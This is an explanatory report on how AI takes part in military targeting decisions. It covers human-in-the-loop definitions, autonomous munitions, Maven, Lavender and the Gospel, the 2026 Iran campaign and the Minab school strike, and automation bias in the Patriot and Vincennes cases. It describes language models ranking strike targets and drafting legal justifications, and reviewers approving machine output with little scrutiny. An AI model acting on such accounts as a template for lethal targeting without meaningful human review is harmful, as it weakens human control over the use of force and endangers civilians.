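# Who decides when AI takes part in military and strategic choices

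## What does it mean to delegate a military decision to a machine?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that performs perception and judgement tasks, to search surveillance images for targets, recommend strikes, guide weapons in flight and analyse crises. Israel's Harpy drone could already detect and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026. More recently, such software has spread to almost every stage between noticing something on the ground and destroying it, and governments disagree about which of those stages people must control. The United States does not support a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but about 30 countries have called for one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense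 Primer* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's own researchers.

Delegating a military decision to a machine means giving it a judgement that a person would otherwise make. Software that labels a truck on a forest road as a rocket launcher is making such a judgement, even if a person still gives the order to fire. A mechanical loader that lifts a shell into a gun only replaces physical labour, which is uncontroversial.

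### Command, control and the kill chain

In the military phrase "command and control", command is the authority to decide, and control is the means of directing forces and correcting them once they are moving. A brigade commander may order a strike because a superior, and ultimately a government, has granted that authority. Control includes the radios, the maps, the staff who read incoming reports, and the procedure for calling off an attack. A commander who loses radio contact with an artillery battery still has command of it but very little control. Control has always depended partly on equipment, and most delegation to machines is delegation of control. Software takes over parts of it while a person keeps command, at least formally.

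The parts of a military decision are easiest to see along the kill chain, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly count six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a mobile rocket launcher has been shelling a town from woods 20 kilometres behind the front, and a brigade wants to destroy the launcher.

The first step is to find the launcher. An analyst could watch hours of drone video, or image-recognition software could scan video from twenty drones at once and flag every vehicle of roughly the right shape. The second step, fixing the launcher, means establishing exactly what and where it is. The analyst might compare the picture with reference photographs, or software could combine it with intercepted radio signals and return a position and a probability, say 87 per cent, that the vehicle is a launcher. Launchers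 drive off after firing, so a drone must then track this one. A pilot can steer the camera by hand, or software can keep the launcher in view and, when it disappears under trees, predict which road it will come out on.

Most of the judgement comes in the step that soldiers call "target". The brigade has to establish whether the launcher is a lawful target, whether anyone lives in the farmhouse 80 metres away, which weapon would be suitable, and whether to strike now or wait. A commander could work through these questions with a map and a legal adviser. Alternatively, a decision-support system (software that sorts information, ranks targets or proposes courses of action) could rank the launcher against eleven other targets, match it with an available gun, estimate the damage to the farmhouse and put one recommendation on a screen. In the "engage" step, a crew may fire the gun, or a munition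 may fly to the wood and steer itself onto the vehicle.

Assessment comes last and gets the least attention. An officer or a program compares images from before and after the strike, and the result informs the next search. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that if the data systems that informed a strike are also used to assess its effects, commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. On this account, a program that mistakes timber lorries for launchers could recommend an attack on a lorry and afterwards record a destroyed launcher.

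### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument about military AI uses the image of a loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that may or may not include a person.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. The launcher appears on an officer's screen, and no weapon attacks it until the officer approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A munition circling over the wood picks out the launcher and begins its dive, and an operator watching the video feed has perhaps ten seconds to abort. If the person isn't paying attention, a system with a human in the loop doesn't strike, but one with a human on the loop does. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the system's actions or can stop them after activation. For example, a munition whose radio link has been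 jammed might search the wood, find a launcher and attack it.

Much of the international debate borrows its vocabulary from the United States. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous system lets operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop, operator-supervised ones to a human on the loop, and autonomous ones to a human out of the loop.

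That match is useful but only approximate. The directive classifies operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because the weapon selects the target, even if an operator is watching and can abort the attack. Under the U.S. Department of Defense definition, a semi-autonomous system may find and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in, provided that an operator keeps the decision to select. In the launcher strike, selecting the target could therefore be the person's only task.

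The semi-autonomous category also covers "fire and forget" missiles, which may be impossible to recall after launch. Those that lock onto a target only in flight qualify if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A weapon's classification can therefore depend on how people use it as well as how it is built. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, says it can run a whole mission under supervision, but its operators reportedly still approve each attack.

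The phrase "specific target group" is harder to interpret. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships; a general class, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the definition does not settle whether an operator selected those targets. The answer determines whether the drones count as semi-autonomous or autonomous.

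Officials use the loop terms even more loosely. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised, unpublished doctrine on targeting, which Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described that June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" because a human initiates actions, and it describes an expected move to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". But a human can initiate an action without approving a specific target, and the official's assurance covers only decisions that count as critical.

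### What the loop leaves out

The deeper problem with the idea of keeping a human in the loop is that it focuses on the approval of an attack, when people and machines may have settled the important questions earlier.

Suppose that the brigade's drones filmed 400 vehicles that morning, and that software put six of them, in order of priority, on the screen of the officer who must approve every strike. The officer examines each one carefully and rejects two. By any definition this is a human in the loop. Yet the officer never saw the other 394 vehicles, and so can correct false alarms but not omissions. If there is time to review only three targets before the launchers move, the ranking also determines which three. The same program supplied the officer's information about each vehicle, including the 87 per cent figure and the estimate for the farmhouse. Annett and Giordano describe this as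 ranking, framing and narrowing, and argue that it constrains independent judgement even when the person keeps the right to decide.

In the opposite case, a commander approves no individual strike. No one has yet seen a launcher. The commander studies the wood for a day, confirms that the villagers have left, and sends a munition with instructions to attack launchers of a certain type within a square of ten kilometres by ten for the next 40 minutes. When the munition dives, nobody is in the loop to approve the attack, and perhaps nobody is on the loop to stop it. But a person has set the type of target, the area and the duration, with more thought than many officers could give to a recommendation on a screen. The commander cannot respond to changes during those 40 minutes, such as a family driving back to collect its belongings.

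US policy accepts the second arrangement in principle. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the setting. According to a Congressional Research Service note (2026) on a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, a person has to judge the setting and choose to send the weapon, but the weapon may then act by itself, so the requirement for human judgment does not imply a human in the loop. Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements, which is true only if "involvement" includes the earlier decision to send the weapon. The main question behind "meaningful human control", the rival standard that many campaigners prefer, is whether that decision is enough.

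### Levels of automation

Engineers faced this problem long before armies did, and they replaced the question of whether a human is in or out of the loop with a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how much of the work of operating an underwater vehicle from a distance should be left to a computer. An operator on a ship has a murky view and a slow link to the vehicle, so they cannot steer every movement of a mechanical arm and have to leave some of the work to the computer.

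Their scale has ten levels. In the version engineers usually cite, the computer offers no help at level 1, offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests a single one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, but does so only when asked at level 8 and only when its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

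In the launcher strike, "human in the loop" can describe several levels of the scale. An officer who chooses from all 400 vehicles is at level 2, one who chooses from six is at level 3, and one who sees a single recommendation with an "approve" button is at level 5. All three approve the specific strike, but each has much less left to decide than the one before. A human on the loop corresponds roughly to level 6.

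A single scale still has to give one number to a system that may be highly automated in one respect and entirely manual in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. It rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper also argues that automation changes what people do and does not simply remove tasks, which matters for later arguments about supervision. The officer with six vehicles on a screen is no longer searching for launchers but checking a program's work, which requires different skills.

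The table rates the two arrangements above on each of the four functions. The ratings are rough, and other analysts might set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Function | Target-ranking software, with an officer and a gun crew | Munition searching a set area for 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: software scans all the drone video | Medium: staff study the area by hand, then the munition's camera makes the final search |
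| Analysis | High: software identifies vehicles, combines signals and estimates damage | Medium: the munition compares shapes with a stored model and takes no account of the surroundings |
| Decision | Medium: software ranks and recommends, and the officer approves each strike | High: the munition selects the vehicle |
| Action | Low: the crew aims and fires | High: the munition steers itself and detonates |

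Definitions of autonomous weapons are based on the lower two rows, so the munition clearly counts as autonomous and the gun does not. The left-hand arrangement might even fall outside the U.S. Department of Defense directive, which does not apply to unguided munitions or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A lawyer could reply that software connected closely enough to a gun is part of the weapon system. Still, the ranking software may influence hundreds of strikes in a week, while the munition carries out only one.

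### Formal authority and actual influence

The person with formal authority to approve an attack has usually also been the one whose judgement actually determines the outcome, but the two roles are now separate.

Formal authority is normally easy to find, because armed forces write it down. The revised US targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use. Influence is harder to trace. Annett and Giordano argue that as systems become more autonomous, human authority matters less at the moment of action and more during design, programming and authorisation, and that it spreads across designers, commanders and operators until it becomes hard to say who determined a result. They describe tendencies and offer no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible enough. For example,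 an engineer who lowers the threshold for flagging a vehicle from 90 to 80 per cent may change which trucks are hit, without having the authority to order a strike on any of them.

Subordinates shaped what commanders saw long before computers were involved. An intelligence officer who drew up a target list in 1944, for example, determined which targets the general saw. But the general could ask the officer why a bridge was missing from the list, and the officer held a rank and was accountable for the work. A ranking program may offer no comparable explanation, and it can produce lists faster than anyone can question them.

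A rough way to judge how much the officer and the software each influence a decision is to imagine replacing them. If the brigade would hit the same vehicles with an officer who approved everything, the original officer's approval had little effect on the outcome. If it would hit different vehicles with software that ranked targets differently, the ranking had a large effect. But a careful officer who receives a hundred sound recommendations will approve them all, just as a careless one would, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. The most informative cases are those in which the software was wrong and a person had the chance to notice.

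## What do machines decide or recommend in current wars?

Very little of the public evidence on AI in combat comes from neutral observers. Manufacturers describe their own drones, intelligence services describe the enemy's, and much of what reporters know about targeting software comes from anonymous officials. The best evidence is about a weapon more than thirty years old.

### Weapons that select targets

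The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its crew decides where and when to launch it. The Harpy then searches for radar signals, and when it detects an enemy radar, it dives into the transmitter. No person chooses which radar it attacks, so Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The judgement left to the machine is narrow, because air-defence radars give off distinctive signals and few civilians operate anything similar. However, the signal doesn't show whether civilians live near the transmitter.

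The Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM, is a more contested case. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Libyan government forces using the drone, without a working link to an operator, to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters during the country's second civil war. Some analysts have inferred that the drone was fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the entire precision strike. Both accounts could be partly true, since a drone may have an autonomous mode that its users never switched on. A flight log or an operator's testimony could settle this, but neither has become public.

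Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that entered service in February 2025, as autonomous. According to Just Security, its sensors and software let it fly where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack a target without an operator. Ukraine can recover crashed drones, so its intelligence service is well placed to know what the V2U carries, but Ukraine is also a party to the war. Wreckage may show that a drone has a camera, a processor and recognition software, but it is much weaker evidence of whether an operator had already marked the target on a given flight.

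In November 2026 an NPR report, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control, and cited experts who think weapons able to choose their own targets are only months away. This is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian account of the V2U, which the report does not discuss, and with the Harpy, which has been choosing radars to attack for decades. Most drones at the front are probably still under remote human control, as the report describes. Just Security found no reports that the United States fields fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the Pentagon has not directly denied it.

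### Why jamming pushes armies towards onboard selection

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. Both sides in Ukraine jam these signals, and a jammer is most effective close to whatever it protects. The link also weakens as the drone drops behind trees and buildings. A pilot is therefore most likely to lose the drone in the last seconds of the flight.

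The simplest remedy leaves the choice of target to the pilot and automates the final approach. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software stores its appearance and keeps steering towards it after the video cuts out. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could do this, according to Just Security, though operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the vehicle. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up alongside.

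A stronger jammer can cut the link before the pilot has found anything to mark. An army might then steer the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which restricts where it can fly, or accept that many drones will be lost. Otherwise the drone has to find and select a target itself, instead of following one the pilot has marked. The engineering difference between these two kinds of drone is fairly small, because software that can recognise a tank after losing sight of it behind a barn can also look for a tank that no pilot has seen.

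Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, falls between the two. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the quadcopters could also correct their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets through their cameras, and detonate on impact. A person may therefore have chosen a row of bombers, while the software may have chosen which bomber in the row to hit. There is no public information on how many drones lost their signal or what those drones did next.

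Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), he says that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. A pilot may know from the infantry that a gun is under a particular net, but the camera shows only the net. An army therefore has good reason to keep the pilot as long as the link to the drone holds.

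### How Maven turns sensor data into ranked targets

The best-documented decision-support system comes from the Pentagon's Project Maven, which launched in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and the data company Palantir took over, as Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* recounts. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

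Maven starts with satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software marks objects in the pictures, and the system combines these marks with the other data. A truck in a photograph and a radio transmitting from the same field can then become a single entry. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told Democracy Now! that the result is "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots that carry coordinates, elevation and a label for friend or foe. Military Times reports that Maven then classifies targets, recommends weapons and produces strike packages (plans that match targets with weapons) in near real time.

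Military Times reports that, by the Defense Department's own data, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. This single figure is hard to interpret because accuracy varies with the weather, the camera and the object. It also covers only the recognition of what an object looks like. Software may correctly recognise a two-storey building without having any information about what people now use it for.

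Language models allow Maven to process documents, which make up a large share of intelligence. Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times. xAI's Grok also runs inside Maven. A Pentagon official says Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (word fragments) on the top-secret network every day, which C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) equates to roughly 1.5 billion words. But the official's list of uses includes recruitment and readiness as well as targeting.

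These models give software a larger role in the "target" step of the kill chain. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners used to ask for a way to destroy a target they had already chosen. Now they ask which targets to attack and with what, and then have the software build the kill chains. Clark adds that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because it combines many kinds of expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reached its answer. The drafted legal justifications may also weaken a check, because lawyers who have to write the case for a strike themselves may discover that there isn't one, whereas they would have to look for the flaw in a fluent draft.

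Even a simple detection can lead to a strike. In October 2019, as US special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the occupants as three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven only detected the vehicle, and a person judged it hostile, but that person might not have faced the decision without the software.

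Supporters of such software say that it makes targeting more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, a companion analysis of early use in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced harm. This counts against the supporters' claim but does not show that Maven caused the increase, since more strikes or looser rules for approving them could have had the same effect.

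### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month. Democracy Now! reported a Trump administration figure of 11,000 at about the same point.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a clip aired by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. If he is right, each planner's output has risen at least 1,200-fold. Sankar's company sells the software, and he offered no records to support the comparison. Officials who took part in a Pentagon inquiry described a smaller gain to the Los Angeles Times. They said that much of the work of preparing target lists took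 several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier wars.

The only sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit over gas turbines in Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI for running the turbines, which power its data centres, without the required permits. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. In support of that request, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared that xAI's Grok had helped US forces deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that they did so within 96 hours and confirms that the declaration is authentic.

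Stanley's statement is good evidence that Grok was in use during the opening strikes, since a senior official would be taking a serious risk by inventing this under oath. But it is poor evidence of what Grok did, because Stanley did not explain how operators used it, as C4ISRNET notes, and the statement was meant to convince a judge that national security depends on xAI's electricity supply. Grok may have picked out targets or summarised reports about them, and Claude was reportedly also in use in the same system.

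Commanders have described the human role only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (the headquarters for the Middle East), said in March that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). In April he told reporters that humans are "always in the loop" (The Morung Express, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer giving a personal view, provides the fullest description in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He writes that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the target and a commander makes the final decision, but he worries that reviewers increasingly validate the software's reasoning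 when they should challenge it.

None of this shows how long reviews took or how many targets the reviewers rejected. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that mistakes will follow because operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Walls had separated the school from the compound since about 2017, and satellite pictures from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One US analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which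 still listed the site as military.

Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that staff fed the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended strikes for the first day. They said some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale intelligence. They also said Central Command's team for assessing danger to civilians, which had shrunk from ten people to one, never looked at the site because planners did not involve it. It is uncertain whether the team's review would have caught the mistake.

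Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials cited by Military Times blame stale data that humans had curated. Fecteau thinks that flawed intelligence was the more likely cause and that operators still checked the strike against satellite imagery.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. People created the false record and did not correct it. Maven then moved it from an old database to a list for the first day of a war, so quickly that people had little time to look at the playground. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. After the strike, Palantir added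 functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. Personnel who had expected the software to do this in February were apparently relying on a feature that did not yet exist.

The Pentagon has published no finding on the Iran school strike. Its inquiry began in March and has been nearly complete for months, but advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. O'Connor reported on 26 November that it had still not appeared. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether AI identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human verified it, and neither question has been officially answered.

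The only official finding on civilian harm comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school and that the attack was a war crime. The mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately, which the mission considered worse than negligence (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out. The White House and the State Department rejected the report (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have made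 its legal case more convincingly.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used at least two systems in Gaza that resemble parts of Maven. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender produces names of suspected militants. The army has been fairly open about the Gospel, which its website described in November 2023 as software that automatically extracts intelligence and generates a recommendation for an analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview before the war that the system produced 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

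Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from one investigation, published in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of the system. They said that Lavender scored almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on how closely their data resembled that of known militants. They also said that, at its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

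The alleged error rate of 10 per cent comes from the same officers. They said that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent were correctly identified, and received general permission to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One officer said that a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people whom the army did not regard as militants. This figure does not measure deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

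The Israeli army denied to the *Guardian* that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The army and the officers contradict each other on whether Lavender makes predictions. Their accounts of review may be compatible, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they say they did. Testimony from six officers with first-hand experience is substantial evidence, even though they are anonymous, but it can't show how typical their units were. Outsiders have seen neither the sample behind the 10 per cent figure nor any record of review times.

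### Which machines select and which recommend

The table sorts the cases by whether a person chose the specific target before the attack.

| System | What the machine does | What people do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Finds a radar and attacks it | Choose the area and launch | Selects |
| V2U | Reportedly finds and attacks targets alone | Launch; any later role is unclear | Probably can select, on the word of Ukrainian intelligence; use unproven |
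| Kargu-2 in Libya | May have attacked without a link | Perform the whole strike, says STM | Unsettled |
| Drones that finish an attack after losing the link | Follow a marked target | Mark the target | Does not select |
| Spiderweb drones | Could prioritise targets within a group | Choose the group | People selected the groups; choice within them unsettled |
| Maven in Iran | Ranks targets, proposes weapons | Review and approve | Recommends |
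| Gospel | Proposes buildings | Review and approve | Recommends |
| Lavender | Lists people, officers say; cross-references data, says the army | Review and approve, for about 20 seconds by one account | Recommends at most; influence on the outcome disputed |

Recordings from the Kargu-2 and V2U drones could settle whether a person approved their strikes. Lavender and Maven are harder to assess, because everyone agrees that a person approved those strikes, but it is unclear how much human review affected the decisions. Finding out would require the armies' records of which recommendations reviewers rejected and why.

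## How well do people supervise military AI?

No army has published figures on how often its reviewers reject a machine's recommendations, so researchers have studied supervision indirectly, through accidents that air-defence crews failed to prevent and experiments in which volunteers take advice from a computer. Both suggest that the power to reject a recommendation does little good when the reviewer has no independent information, no practice at judging the machine, or only a few seconds to think.

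### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as an officer approving a strike on a timber lorry because software has labelled it a rocket launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a real launcher in the video because the software hasn't flagged it.

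If a program is right 99 times in 100 and an unaided officer is right 90 times, the officer should usually follow the program's advice. Deference becomes bias when the officer relies on the program more than its record justifies, or stops looking at evidence that would show when it is wrong.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. For example, an analyst might overrule a correct warning that a building is a school. But some refusals are right, as when a Soviet officer distrusted a false warning of American missiles in 1983. Rejection and approval rates are therefore not informative until somebody establishes which recommendations were sound.

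More reliable machines can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 recommendations and found nothing wrong has good reason to expect nothing wrong with the next one. Annett and Giordano also expect military staffs to question AI systems less as the systems prove fast and consistent, but they offer no data.

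### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of these problems in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Designers also ask the operator to watch over a machine they installed because it does the job better than the operator.

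Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who takes over only in emergencies faces the hardest task with the least practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has to work out what is happening without that preparation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

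John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, saw much the same among missile crews. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017) replies in *Patriot Wars* that it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automation. He adds that simulators only partly solve the problem, because it is hard to train crews for the extreme situations in which they are most needed.

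Operators can lose skill through narrow training as well as through automation. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied" because their training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. A different syllabus might have preserved the skill even with the same software.

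### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (a human in the loop), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

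On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. With about one minute to decide, they sent a radio signal requesting identification, got no reply and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

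The inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This fits automation bias, but it was one of eight contributory factors. The classification rules were far too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and it could not see the wider air picture because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Even a more sceptical crew would have had very little to check the symbol against.

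After this accident, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

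Trust in the false track played a part. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. But the safeguard of a human decision failed because the officer who made it did not know or remember that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode.

Patriot's error rate depends on whether mistakes are counted per engagement or per friendly flight. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of how the Army handled the human side of the system, counts 11 engagements by US units. Nine were against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties near about 60 Patriot units, which created millions of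 chances for the radars to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If software misclassifies one friendly flight in 20,000, it produces about two false alarms in 41,000 flights. If only nine real missiles arrive in the same month, about two of the eleven alarms are false, and a crew that trusts every alarm will be wrong that often.

Patriot's software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so the case is weak evidence about how often modern AI misidentifies things, but it is better evidence about how organisations prepare supervisors. Earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem, Hawley writes, but the information never reached operator training, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. When the Army tested revised software and a new command post in 2006, similar shootdowns occurred in the trial.

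### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The Vincennes case is often cited alongside Patriot, but the failure was nearly the reverse. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system combined radar tracks and could direct missiles at targets. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with what Aegis had recorded.

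The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But several men in the ship's combat centre reported that it was descending and speeding up towards them, and they identified it as an F-14 fighter. One operator had picked up a military code, which the inquiry thought probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the Airbus had just left. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after hearing of a possible threat. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

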